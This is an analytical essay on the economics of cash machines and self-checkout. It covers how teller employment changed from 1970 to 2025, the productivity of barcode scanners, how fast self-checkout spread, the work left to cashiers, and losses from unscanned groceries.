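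Some states set strict limits on banks' cash machines. Until 1980, an Illinois bank could have only two machines away from its premises, both within 3,500 yards (about two miles) of its main office. After that it could add two a year, up to a total of ten, at first only within its home county. It had to share any machine beyond the 3,500 yards with other banks. Until 1983, Massachusetts barred out-of-state banks from sharing machines in the state, with a narrow exception for existing ones.

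These laws probably affected where machines went and who owned them more than they reduced the total number. The Comptroller's 1982 definition covered only machines at "a location separate from the main office or a domestic branch", so a national bank could put one in the wall of any branch it already had. The 35% annual growth from 1973 to 1981 also happened while courts were treating off-site machines as branches. The distinction between owning and using a machine allowed supermarkets to run networks too. In Florida the Publix chain ran its own and charged for each transaction, and Safeway was planning one in California.

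### Twenty-seven cents or $1.07

The usual explanation for banks' enthusiasm is that machines were far cheaper than tellers. The figures most often quoted are 27 cents for a transaction at a machine and $1.07 for one with a teller. The Senate Banking Committee's chart *ATM's Cut Bank Transaction Costs* credits both figures to Gemini Consulting in 1996, and BankersOnline's *Statistics, Facts, & Such* names the same firm. The chart gives no sample or list of the costs included. It also dates from 27 years after Chemical Bank's first machine, so it cannot show what banks expected to save when they began buying machines.

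Other estimates varied widely. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology*, put the cost of a transaction at 40 cents by machine and between 90 cents and $2 by teller. But American Banker's *ATM and Teller Strategies for Branch and Delivery Systems* reported that the two cost about the same in many cases. A teller could handle 30 to 35 transactions an hour, at a labour cost of around 30 to 35 cents each. Most of the remaining cost of serving a customer in person was the branch itself, which the bank kept paying for unless it closed the branch.

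The disagreement is largely about whether to count average cost or avoidable cost. If the $1.07 for a teller transaction includes a share of the building, replacing that transaction saves the bank perhaps 35 cents in labour. After paying 27 cents for the machine, the bank is 8 cents better off instead of 80. Even that assumes the customer makes the same number of withdrawals, and customers who can get cash at any hour tend to take out less at a time and come back more often. Two machine withdrawals cost 54 cents, more than the 35 cents saved by replacing one teller withdrawal.

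Estimates for the whole industry suggest that cash machines cost banks more than they earned or saved. Bradbury's *ATM Surcharges and the Expansion of Consumer Choice* cites Federal Reserve figures showing that machines cost banks an average of $10,445 a year more than they earned between 1991 and 1995. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the machines had added $1.5 billion to banks' costs and saved less than $200 million on tellers. Bradbury was writing for the Cato Institute against a proposed ban on machine fees, so low profits suited his argument. Consumer groups on the other side calculated that banks had gained $2.2 billion in 1995, but they assumed that every machine transaction replaced one by a teller. That assumption is hard to accept because banks kept most of their tellers.

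Banks may have kept buying machines because they were competing for depositors. A bank without machines risked losing customers to one that had them, even if the industry as a whole saved little. The economist David Humphrey, whom Bradbury quotes, concluded that depositors had probably gained more than the banks through convenience, which does not appear in the banks' accounts.

### Surcharges and the second wave

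When a customer used another bank's machine, the customer's bank paid the machine's owner an interchange fee. In the early 1980s the national network Cirrus set this fee at 50 cents per withdrawal. Most networks barred the owner from also charging the customer. A bank could justify a machine in a busy branch by its use to the bank's own depositors, but a machine in a small shop had to cover its costs from interchange fees.

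Twenty-three states passed laws allowing cash machine owners to add a surcharge, and the Justice Department began to ask whether the networks' ban on surcharges was anti-competitive. Cirrus and its main rival, Plus, dropped the ban in 1996. According to Bradbury, the number of transactions a low-cost machine needed to break even then fell from 3,000 a month to 500.

The higher the surcharge, the fewer transactions a cash machine needs to be worthwhile. With only a 50-cent interchange fee, it takes 3,000 transactions a month to bring in $1,500. Adding a $1 surcharge reduces that to 1,000, and a $2.50 surcharge reduces it to 500. At these lower volumes, many more shops, bars and petrol stations become worthwhile sites.

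Manufacturers shipped 40% more machines in 1996 than in 1995, and almost half went to owners other than banks and savings institutions. The share of convenience stores with a machine rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Surcharges may not explain all of the growth that followed, because Congress also exempted national banks' off-site machines from branching law in 1996. But federal branching law had not applied to machines that shops owned, so the exemption cannot easily explain why shops bought more of them.

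The national counts below show how much the pace changed. They come from different sources, including a retrospective by ATM Marketplace, so small differences between the growth rates mean little.

| Period | Machines at end of period | Average growth per year | Source of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1981 | about 11 times the 1973 number | 35% | *Retail Financial Services* |
| 1985–1989 | 72,600 | 5% | Bátiz-Lazo; The Christian Science Monitor |
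| 1989–1992 | 94,822 | 9% | The Christian Science Monitor; ATM Marketplace |
| 1992–1995 | about 123,000 | 9% | ATM Marketplace; Bátiz-Lazo |
| 1995–2001 | 345,000–350,000 | 19% | Bátiz-Lazo; ATM Marketplace |

The country eventually had more than three times as many cash machines as a forecaster could reasonably have predicted in 1989. Growth had slowed from 35% a year to 5%, and an S-curve fitted at that point would have suggested a limit of about 100,000 machines. The new pricing rule raised the limit on the number of machines, although their basic job had not changed.

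The United States had about 250 cash machines per million people in 1985 and, based on the totals in ATM Marketplace (2002), about 1,150 around 2000. Growth then levelled off. International Monetary Fund data on IndexMundi's *United States* page show 166 machines per 100,000 adults in 2004 and 174 in 2009. The number of machines relative to population took roughly 15 to 20 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that plateau, about half as long as dial telephones took.

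The number of ATM transactions grew by 8.5% a year between 1985 and 2000, according to Hayashi and Wang, or about 3.4-fold overall. The number of machines rose more than fivefold, so the average machine handled far fewer transactions in 2000 than in 1985. In a 1997 survey reported by ATM Marketplace, machines away from bank premises made up 42% of the total but handled only 25% of transactions. On average, each handled less than half as many as a machine at a bank.

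Surcharges also undid some of the benefit of sharing. In a 1997 survey by the American Bankers Association, about a quarter of customers said they now used only their own bank's machines because of the fees. Knittel and Stango, in *Compatibility and Pricing with Indirect Network Effects*, found that as fees rose, the price of a bank account depended more on how many machines the bank itself owned. A large bank's own network was again an advantage over smaller rivals, even though customers had more machines within reach than ever.

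## What happened to bank tellers

American banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, although the country had about 400,000 cash machines by 2010. Over the next 15 years the number of tellers fell by roughly 40%, even though cash machines had already stopped spreading. Economists and politicians have often cited the stable numbers up to 2010 to reassure people about automation, sometimes long after the decline had begun.

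### Cheaper branches and a different job

The economist James Bessen, who made the history of tellers well known, showed in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that their numbers did not fall as banks rapidly added ATMs from the mid-1990s. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), he put the growth in teller numbers since 2000 at 2.0% a year, faster than the labour force grew. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, reports that the number of tellers rose about 10%, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Tellers became a smaller share of all workers over that period.

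Following Bessen, Autor offers two reasons. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments, which banks call relationship banking.

The point about selling rests on a more general argument that automating one task in a job can make a worker's skill at the remaining tasks more valuable. Autor illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In it, a product is worth something only if every step in making it works. Suppose serving a customer takes two steps and each goes right 80% of the time, so the whole service succeeds 64% of the time. If the teller improves at one step from 80% to 90%, the success rate rises by 8 percentage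 points. If a machine has already made the other step perfect, the same improvement raises it by 10 points.

It is less clear how far tellers became sales staff. According to *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, tellers may recommend a product but refer interested customers to a colleague. Their median pay in May 2025 was $43,030 a year, 16% below the median for all occupations. Autor also warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic". He thought a teller who could count money but not build relationships with customers would probably do badly at a modern bank.

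### Branches times tellers per branch

The number of tellers equals the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers per branch. If tellers per branch fall by a fraction f, the number of branches must grow by a factor of 1/(1 - f) to keep the number of tellers constant. If f is one third, that means 50% more branches.

Between 1988 and 2004, according to Autor, tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Taking these as exactly a third and 40%, the new total is

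2/3 × 1.40 = 0.93

of the old one. Bessen's more precise figures are a fall from 20 tellers per urban branch to 13 and a 43% rise in branches, which also give 0.93. New branches made up for most of the jobs lost in each branch, but urban branches still ended up with about 7% fewer tellers.

The real fall was probably larger. Bessen's figures match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve study that defines them differently. In that study, the fall from 20 to 13 refers to all employees in a branch, not only tellers. The 43% rise in urban branches covers only commercial banks and runs to 2006. Many of these banks' additional branches replaced those of savings associations, which traditionally took deposits and made home loans. The number of urban branches across both kinds of institution rose by only 13%.

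Savings associations had about 13 employees per urban branch in 1988 and 12 in 2004. By a rough calculation, the combined staff of all urban branches fell by about 18% if savings associations owned a third of those branches in 1988, and by 16% to 20% if they owned between a quarter and two-fifths. Rural commercial banks went from 22 employees per branch to 14 while increasing their branches by 27%, which implies that their total staff fell by 19%.

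More branches therefore can't explain why the number of tellers rose between 1980 and 2010. The move into sales can't explain it either, because the 13 employees per branch already include any tellers kept on to sell products. Part of the explanation may be that the periods differ. Bessen notes that bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, fell through the 1990s and then grew again, so teller numbers could have fallen between 1988 and 2004 but risen over the full 30 years. Tellers may also have become a larger share of branch staff, which Hannan and Hanweck did not measure. Their study leaves out credit unions, which also employ tellers.

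### Why banks opened more branches

Cash machines could have caused the growth in branches only if banks responded strongly to a fairly small saving. On the cost figures given earlier, a teller's labour was perhaps 35 cents of the $1.07 cost of a counter transaction, or about a third. Cutting tellers per branch by a third would then reduce the cost of running a branch by about 11%, before counting the cost of the machines. To keep the total number of tellers level, banks would have to respond to that saving by opening 50% more branches.

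Banks had other reasons to expand. During the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed their limits on branches. Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and compared each market's growth in branches with the national trend. Allowing branches anywhere in a state was associated with about 10% more branches in urban markets and 5% more in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been especially strict, the number of banking offices grew by about 66% between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27% for commercial bank offices nationally.

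Customers were also becoming more numerous and richer. In urban markets, 10% more people meant about 7% more branches, and 10% more income per person meant about 6% more. Between 1988 and 2005 the American population grew by 21% and real disposable income by nearly 66%, or about 37% per person. Applying the urban estimates to these national figures gives

1.21^0.70 × 1.37^0.60 = 1.38

or 38% more branches, about three times the actual increase of 13%. The calculation is crude because the estimates come from differences between local markets. Still, it suggests that population, income and deregulation could account for all the growth in branches without any contribution from cash machines. Something must even have held the growth back, and the machines are one candidate, since they saved customers some trips to a branch.

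Some evidence supports Bessen's explanation. Hannan and Hanweck found that staff per branch fell most in the markets where the number of branches grew fastest. Banks may have opened more branches there because each one needed fewer people. But the new branches may also have been small, like the counters banks were opening in supermarkets. Hannan and Hanweck do not claim to know whether the fall in staff per branch or the growth in branches came first.

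The effect of cash machines on teller jobs depends on why banks opened more branches. If they did so because the machines made branches cheaper, the machines created teller jobs as well as removing them. If most of the branches would have opened anyway, banks would have employed more tellers without the machines, so the machines reduced teller employment even though the total stayed stable. The evidence on income and deregulation makes such a loss more likely, although nobody has measured its size.

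### The fall after 2010

By 1975, some people expected electronic banking to make branches unnecessary. George Mitchell, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that year that banks were still opening offices because they had misread the trend in technology. The United States had about 30,000 branches then and about 80,000 in 2018, according to *The Branch Puzzle* (Anenberg, Chang and colleagues, 2018).

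The number of tellers began a long decline after 2010. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. He argues that the cash machine automated one part of a visit to the bank, whereas the smartphone removed the reason for the visit. Customers at a branch might still need a person for something the machine couldn't do, and the bank could use the occasion to sell them a loan, but customers who deposit a cheque by photographing it at home don't need to visit the branch.

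Branches did eventually close in large numbers. Commercial bank branches per person have fallen by nearly 30% since their 2009 peak, according to Oks, and Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that 36% of bank customers called branches their main way of banking in 2007, but 9% did in 2025.

Mobile banking affected jobs much sooner than the cash machine had. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and by 2016 full-time teller employment had fallen by 29% from its 2010 level. Mobile banking spread quickly partly because customers had bought the phones themselves, for other purposes. A bank had to write and maintain an app, but it did not have to buy a machine for each new location and keep it filled with cash.

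New laws helped too. The Check 21 Act of 2003 let banks process cheques without moving the original paper, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits it with helping make deposits by phone possible. Schickling adds that a law passed in 2000 gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink ones. Most of the legal obstacles here were gone before the technology arrived.

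### Reconciling the numbers

Oks's figure of 332,000 tellers for 2010 is much lower than Autor's 550,000 and the figure of about 600,000 in *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, mainly because Oks counts only full-time tellers. Bessen counts full-time equivalents, dividing tellers' total hours in census surveys by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year. Two half-time tellers therefore count as one in Bessen's measure, two in a count of jobs and none in Oks's.

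| Year | Number of tellers | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | all tellers | Ford School |
| 1980 | 500,000 | all tellers | Autor |
| 2010 | 550,000–600,000 | all tellers | Autor; Ford School |
| 2010 | 332,000 | full-time only | Oks |
| 2016 | 235,000 | full-time only | Oks |
| 2022 | 164,000 | full-time only | Oks |
| 2025 | 339,200 | all teller jobs | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

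The total number of tellers fell by between 38% and 43% from 2010 to 2025. Comparing Oks's figure for 2010 with the official one for 2025 would misleadingly show slight growth, because the two figures don't both count all tellers. The number of full-time tellers fell by 51% between 2010 and 2022. Full-time jobs may have disappeared faster than part-time ones, or the surveys may just differ.

The table also shows that most of the growth since 1970 came before 1980, when cash machines were still uncommon. The number of tellers rose by about two-thirds in the 1970s and by only 10 to 20% over the next three decades.

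The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of tellers will fall a further 13%, to 294,500, by 2035. It expects online and mobile banking to reduce branch visits, and machines to reduce the number of tellers in each branch. Video kiosks will let one teller serve customers at several branches, and newer cash machines can do jobs such as issuing debit cards.

### Was it the phone?

The timing of branch closures is a problem for Oks's account. Full-time teller employment fell by 29% between 2010 and 2016, but Anenberg and colleagues found that the number of branches was level until 2012 and only slightly lower by 2018. Banks must therefore have cut staff inside their branches before they closed many of them, so closures can't explain the early job losses. Mobile banking could still have caused those losses if customers were visiting branches less often.

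Branch closures explain more of the decline over the whole period, about half of it. Since 2009, the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% and the population has grown by about a tenth, so the total number of branches has fallen by a little over 20%. Total teller employment fell by about 40%, so the average branch must also have roughly 20 to 25% fewer tellers, which explains the rest of the decline.

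Teller use was also falling before customers had smartphones. The average office handled 11,700 teller transactions a month in 1992 and 6,400 in 2013, according to a study cited in Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught*. Cash machines, debit cards and online banking must have caused much of that 45% fall, because the iPhone was on sale for only the last six years of the period. The two figures don't show whether the decline sped up after 2007.

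Online banking alone seems to have been a poor substitute for a branch, which supports Oks's emphasis on the phone rather than the home computer. The share of households using online banking rose from 4% in 1995 to 64% in 2013, yet teller employment held up for most of that time. In a 2016 survey that Anenberg and colleagues analysed, online users with a current account were only 2 percentage points less likely than other account holders to have visited their branch in the past year. Among savers, the difference was 12 points.

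But the survey covers phones as well as computers, and its results are a problem for Oks too. Nine years after the iPhone appeared, about 84% of households with an account had visited a branch in the past year. That figure does not measure how often they went, so a household that had cut its visits from fifty a year to one would still be counted. Branches could therefore lose most of their teller work while most households still visited occasionally.

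That occasional use still matters to banks. More than a third of households chose their main bank chiefly for the location of its offices. Older people gave this reason more often, but people born in different decades gave similar answers at the same age. Anenberg and colleagues infer that today's young customers may come to value branches as they age, but caution that the comparison relies on people who reached middle age before mobile banking existed.

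Bank mergers can also close branches. Earlier research described by Hannan and Hanweck found that a merger between banks with offices in the same postal area tended to reduce the number of offices there. The Kansas City Fed's *Did Local Factors Contribute to the Decline in Bank Branches* (2019) found that local competition had more influence on where branches opened and closed after the financial crisis than before it. But banks also merged in large numbers during the 1990s, when the number of commercial bank branches was growing. A merger that closes one of two neighbouring branches should also send more customers to the other, so mergers don't explain why the remaining branches needed fewer tellers.

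The financial crisis of 2008 may have influenced the timing of the decline. Branch numbers have usually fallen after periods of financial distress, according to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation statement reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *Old School Still the Way to Go*. Oks rejects the crisis as the cause because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007 and kept falling after the banks had recovered. The previous banking crisis supports his view, since bank failures peaked in 1989 and branch growth picked up again in 1994.

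Low interest rates after the crisis are a better rival explanation, which Oks does not discuss. Banks open branches to attract deposits that they can lend or invest, and Hannan and Hanweck found that urban markets had about 3% fewer branches when the return on those funds was 10% lower. If returns halved, as they roughly did after 2007, the same estimate implies about 20% fewer branches. But the number fell much less than that by 2016, and the steep rise in rates in 2022 and 2023 did not end the decline.

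The decline in teller jobs began before the pandemic. Of the 168,000 full-time jobs lost between 2010 and 2022, 97,000 had gone by 2016. Employment recovered slightly at the end of the decade, then fell sharply during the pandemic, when many customers had to manage without a branch. It did not recover afterwards, which suggests that the pandemic sped up a change in customers' habits already under way.

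Declining cash use is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from mobile banking. People who pay by card need fewer withdrawals, whether from a teller or a machine, and debit cards were spreading well before 2007. Oks treats card and phone payments as part of the same change. If cards account for much of the drop in branch visits, the iPhone was only one of several technologies responsible, and the deployment lag was longer than its 2007 launch suggests.

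### The story in politics

In June 2011 President Barack Obama used cash machines to explain why businesses needed fewer workers. "You use an ATM, you don't go to a bank teller," he said, as quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. Teller employment had been broadly stable for the previous three decades, but a long decline was just beginning.

Vice President J. D. Vance later drew the opposite lesson, telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that the country had more tellers than when the cash machine was created, and that they earned fairly good wages. Oks replies that there are now far fewer. On the counts above, Vance's claim about teller numbers is narrowly true if the comparison starts in 1970, because the count rose from just under 300,000 to 339,200. But the American labour force has roughly doubled since then, and there are about a third fewer tellers than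 in 1980.

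## Self-checkout: spread, savings and losses

Self-checkout required an earlier technology, the barcode scanner, and packets with codes it could read. Supermarkets began to install scanners in 1974, but fewer than a third of American supermarkets had them ten years later.

### The barcode scanner

Wallace Flint had described the idea in a Harvard master's thesis in 1932, and Norman Joseph Woodland and Bernard Silver applied for a patent on something similar in 1949. Little came of either until a committee of supermarkets, wholesalers and food manufacturers agreed on a standard code in the early 1970s. A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, became the first to use it in June 1974. Cashiers elsewhere still keyed in each price from a sticker on the packet.

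Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, measured how scanners affected the stores that bought them early. She matched about 3,700 installations to census records of individual stores. She then compared the change in revenue per dollar of payroll at stores that had scanners by 1982 with the change at stores that installed them in 1983 or 1984. She left out stores that still had none at the end of 1984 because early buyers were larger than those stores and were already becoming more productive, so including them would have overstated the scanners' effect.

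Labour productivity rose by about 4.5% on average. Sales did not change measurably, so the gain came from a smaller payroll. The average store saved about $36,500 a year, in 1982 dollars, out of a payroll of $816,000. In the first year the gain was only about 2.2%, perhaps because managers spent time on the installation and cashiers had to learn the system.

Basker estimates that a scanning system for a store of this size cost about $300,000, also at 1982 prices. Saving $36,500 a year, the store would need more than eight years to recover that, before paying for maintenance or interest, and some stores were replacing their scanners well before then. The early scanners therefore probably lost money. This estimate depends heavily on the price of the system. One former employee of the manufacturer NCR remembered a list price of only $4,200 in 1974. Basker could not explain the difference, but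 IBM's quotation of $133,100 for ten lanes in 1976 is much closer to her figure.

She concludes that low profits held scanners back more than the difficulty of coordinating shops and manufacturers did. Profits did not rise quickly after the industry agreed on a code, as they should have if coordination had been the main obstacle.

The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because a scanner saves little time if the cashier still has to key in most of the prices. About 2,000 manufacturers had signed up to print barcodes when the first scanner was installed, and nearly 13,000 had by the end of 1984. Packaged goods usually got barcodes before fresh food did. Basker's estimates imply a productivity gain of only 1.4% for a store that got half its revenue from packaged groceries, but 5.7% for one that got 70%. She calculates that each additional barcoded product was worth about $28 a year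 to a store with a scanner, but the manufacturer had to change the packaging. This network effect, like the one among banks sharing cash machines, means that scanners were unprofitable partly because too few manufacturers had adopted barcodes.

Stores also could not get the full benefit of scanners at first. With prices held in a computer, they no longer needed to put a price sticker on every packet, but consumer groups and unions opposed removing the stickers, and some states required them. Only half of stores had stopped using them by 1989. The president of one Michigan chain estimated in 1986 that the stickers cost about $25,000 per store a year, which is about two-thirds of what the scanner itself saved. Early buyers did not give automatic stock control and ordering, which later became a major benefit, as a reason for installing scanners.

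### From one chain's trial to most supermarkets

The first self-checkout machines went into Kroger supermarkets in Atlanta in 1986, according to The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*. A Kroger vice president told a newspaper in 1987 that shoppers took longer at the machines but thought they were quicker because they were doing the scanning themselves, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026).

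In 1999, thirteen years after the trial, only 6% of American supermarkets had self-checkout. By 2003, 38% did, according to Moradi and colleagues. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of about 0.57 a year and would take about eight years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 38 years for dial telephones. Supermarkets already had scanners and a barcode on nearly every packet by then. A chain could add four machines to a store without changing its other tills, while AT&T had no equally cheap way to try out automatic switching.

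Adoption may have slowed after 2003. *Self Checkout*, a guide from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that studies stock losses, dates the first machines to the late 1980s and early 1990s but says their use became much more extensive only in the "last 5-7 years". The pandemic gave retailers more reasons to install them, because workers were scarce and retailers wanted to keep customers away from staff.

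Moradi and colleagues cite one industry measure that put self-checkout in 96% of American grocery stores by the early 2020s. ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) also reports 96%, for the grocery retailers in an international survey of 93 companies. This is weak confirmation, because the survey was open only to retailers that already used self-checkout, were trying it or planned to.

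Nearly every American grocery store had self-checkout, but the machines handled only 29% of transactions, by the same measure that put adoption at 96%. A June 2026 study of 39 retailers in eleven countries, including the United States, found a share of 54% in stores that had the machines. Counting only such stores would raise the American share to about 30%, so that difference can't explain the gap. The two figures cover different years, countries and retailers, so the gap is a poor measure of growth.

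Self-checkout's share of sales is lower still. Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that the 54% of transactions brought in 41% of sales. The average basket at a machine was therefore worth about three-fifths of the average basket at a staffed till:

(0.41/0.54) / (0.59/0.46) = 0.59

Company policy, as well as customers' preferences, can limit how much a store uses its self-checkout machines. For *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, Andrews interviewed 15 managers at seven stores of a supermarket chain in the north-eastern United States. One told him that the company wanted no more than about 17% of each store's business to go through self-checkout, because it regarded personal service as part of what customers were paying for. A forecaster who used that cap to estimate what customers would accept or what the machines could do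 would have been wrong.

### What the machine does

At the usual fixed machine, the customer passes each item over a scanner. The machine reads the barcode, looks up the price and adds it to the bill. Loose fruit and vegetables often have no barcode, so the customer weighs them and picks the name from a list on the screen. Many machines also have a scale under the bagging area and compare the weight of the bag with that of the scanned items. If the weights differ, the machine stops and reports an unexpected item in the bagging area, and an attendant has to come. At the end the customer pays by card or cash.

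Self-checkout mostly shifts the cashier's work to the customer rather than automating it. A scanner at a staffed till already looks up the prices and adds them up. The customer now does the scanning and, in many shops, the bagging, while the machine takes over only the payment. Checking the weight is a new task, which the store needs because it has less control over a customer than over a cashier it has trained and can dismiss.

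The attendant approves sales of alcohol, cancels items that customers have scanned by mistake, clears false alarms, changes the receipt paper and watches for theft. The stores Andrews visited aimed to have one attendant for every four machines. A 2006 study he cites found that customers needed help one time in three. At that rate, if four machines each served 20 customers an hour, an attendant would step in about every two minutes. One manager told him a machine broke down roughly once a day.

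Other systems change this division of work. With "scan and go", customers use a handheld scanner or their own phones to scan items as they take them off the shelf. The clothing chain Uniqlo attaches radio tags to its products so that the checkout machine can detect them without scanning. A few stores have used cameras to eliminate the checkout.

### What is left for the cashier

Cashiers told Moradi and colleagues that at self-checkout they attended to several people at once, most of whom had a problem or had set off an alarm. Work at the ordinary tills became harder too, because shoppers with a few simple items went to the machines and left the cashiers with the full trolleys. Checking on customers and correcting them also created tension between them and the cashiers, who tried to ease it by blaming the machine or being especially attentive.

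The researchers recruited the first ten of the 22 cashiers through a workers' rights organisation and an internet forum called "retailhell", which probably attracts people who dislike their jobs. They therefore recruited the other 12 through Facebook advertisements, and noticed no meaningful difference in what the two groups said. They also cite a survey by Eom and Schneider, in which workers in stores with self-checkout reported more rudeness from customers. The Shift Project, which surveyed more than 14,000 workers at 135 large service companies, raises the possibility that the machines are only part of the cause. If a store cuts its staff by more than the machines can make up for, customers wait longer for help and take out their frustration on the remaining workers.

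Automating only the payment can make cashiers faster. The economists Jie Gong and Ivan Png ran a field experiment in a Singapore supermarket chain that had converted some of its tills so that cashiers only scanned and customers paid at a machine. Cashiers rotated between these tills and conventional ones, so the experiment compared the same people doing both kinds of work (Guo 2025, *How Does Automation Affect Worker Productivity?*). Cashiers scanned more than 10% faster when they did not also have to take payment, and slower cashiers benefited most. Gong and Png ruled out two other explanations, that different customers chose the new tills and that cashiers were improving with practice. They attribute the gain to sparing cashiers the effort of switching between two tasks.

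This is a rise in productivity, unlike shifting scanning to customers, who are usually slower at it than cashiers. The 10% figure leaves out the time cashiers saved by not handling payments, so the total gain per cashier was larger. But customers still have to operate the payment machine, and the experiment does not show how many cashiers a store could do without.

A Korean study comes closer to that question. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, used daily records from 20 stores of an office-supplies chain between January 2021 and May 2023. Three of the stores installed self-checkout during that time. The study compares the change at those three with the change at the other 17 over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. The installations had these effects at the staffed tills:

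| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Transactions | down about 16% |
| Average value of a transaction | up about 7% |
| Cashiers working per day | down about 4% |
| Transactions per cashier | down about 10% |

Self-checkout reduced the number of customers cashiers served by about a sixth, but it reduced the number of cashiers by only one in 25. Each cashier handled fewer transactions, but those that remained were larger, so cashiers were less idle than the last row suggests. This fits the American cashiers' complaint that self-checkout leaves them with the orders that are harder to process.

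The fall in the number of cashiers is the least certain of these results. The average store had 2.6 cashiers a day, so a 4% fall is about a tenth of one cashier. When Kim and colleagues compared each adopting store with only the most similar other store, the fall disappeared, and the paper describes staffing as stable in some passages and reduced in others. The count covers only employees who rang up a sale, so it would miss anyone who moved from a till to helping customers at the machines. Only three stores adopted self-checkout, so a new manager at one of them or a new competitor nearby could have affected all the results.

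The managers in Andrews's study also said that self-checkout had not reduced the hours they scheduled, and one said she had scheduled as many as before or more. Managers have an obvious reason to tell a researcher that nobody lost work, but these stores had trouble filling jobs at the starting wage of $6.60 an hour, so they had little to gain by dismissing cashiers. The union contract also barred the company from dismissing anyone because of the new machines. The savings came later and were less visible, because when a cashier left, the manager might not hire another. High turnover made this possible without layoffs, much as it had eased the switch to dial telephones. A study of the first year or two could therefore easily find no effect on jobs.

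### Unscanned groceries

Retailers call the stock they lose to theft, error or damage "shrink", and usually express it as a share of sales. Self-checkout adds to it in several ways. A customer may fail to scan an item, by accident or on purpose. A customer can also weigh five pounds of shrimp as bananas, which would cut the bill from about $55 to about $4 at the prices one of Andrews's managers quoted. Others stick the barcode of a cheap product on an expensive one. In a "walkaway", the customer leaves without paying, sometimes because a card payment has failed and nobody noticed.

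The largest study of these losses is the *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, the source of the 54% figure above. ECR Retail Loss commissioned the study, and Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, led it. The 39 retailers that took part had combined sales of €1 trillion a year. According to the University of Leicester, store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after self-checkout was introduced. The Grocer reports that stores with the machines also lost 33% more than stores without them.

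Neither comparison isolates the effect of the machines. Retailers may have installed them first in large, busy stores, which could have had more theft anyway. This is less of a problem for the 22% figure, which comes from following stores over time, but shoplifting may have been rising everywhere while they were installing the machines. Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) notes that losses also rise with the share of transactions that go through self-checkout. Because these three rough comparisons agree, they are better evidence together than any one alone, although busy stores could also be the ones that use their machines most.

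Between 1% and 4.8% of self-checkout transactions include a missed scan, which costs the store €2.50 on average. Customers choose the wrong product from the list in about 0.2% of transactions, which costs €1.50 each time. Over 1,000 transactions, missed scans cost the store between €25 and €120, and wrong choices about €3. Walkaways are much rarer but cost €88 each, about as much as 35 missed scans.

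Nobody knows how much of this loss is theft, which matters for what a retailer should do about it. Retailers' estimates of the malicious share ranged from 6% to 80%, and the average in the 2022 survey was 48%. These estimates vary too widely to support the claim Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss made to The Grocer, that most of the loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes".

Mistakes are certainly common. In 2018 an earlier study for the same group examined 20,000 scan-and-go baskets in which staff had rescanned every item, and found at least one error in 43% of them. Beck (2018), in *Self-checkout in Retail*, calculates that a customer with 50 items has a 60% chance of making at least one. If the chance p is the same for every item, then

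1 - (1 - p)^50 = 0.60

which makes p about 1.8%. On the same assumption the chance of an error is about 17% for ten items and 84% for 100, close to Beck's own figure of almost nine in ten for the largest baskets. Spot checks of only a few items per basket had found errors in just 2.9% of cases, so a retailer relying on them would have thought the system far safer than it was.

### Reducing the losses

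Several measures seem to help reduce losses. When the screen asked customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% corrected the mistake. Showing customers video of themselves on screen reduced losses by 12%, and technology that detects missed scans reduced them by 9%. At one retailer, gates that open only for customers who have paid cut walkaways by 28%.

The retailer with the gates also reported that losses at the store fell by 30 to 40 basis points (hundredths of one per cent of sales) over 12 months. That is surprisingly large. Fuels Market News' *New report reveals the extent of losses from self checkout* quotes an earlier estimate from the same group that grocery retailers lose about 67 basis points in all. If self-checkout raises this by a third, it adds about 22 points, which is less than the reported drop. The store may have had unusually high losses before the gates went in.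 Gates can also stop shoplifters who don't use self-checkout, so not all of the drop should count as a reduction in self-checkout losses.

Controls can also make the machines slower and more irritating. In one of Beck's case studies, stores whose machines had no weight check lost 147% more than stores without self-checkout. Even so, some retailers had switched the weight check off because it worsened customers' experience. Each alarm also takes up an attendant's time, which reduces the labor savings the machines are supposed to provide.

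Retailers may be getting better at managing self-checkout losses. Convenience Store reports that total losses in the 2026 study were no higher than in 2018, while The Grocer reports that losses from self-checkout rose as a share of store sales. Both can be true if other losses fell, or if self-checkout's share of losses grew only because more customers used it.

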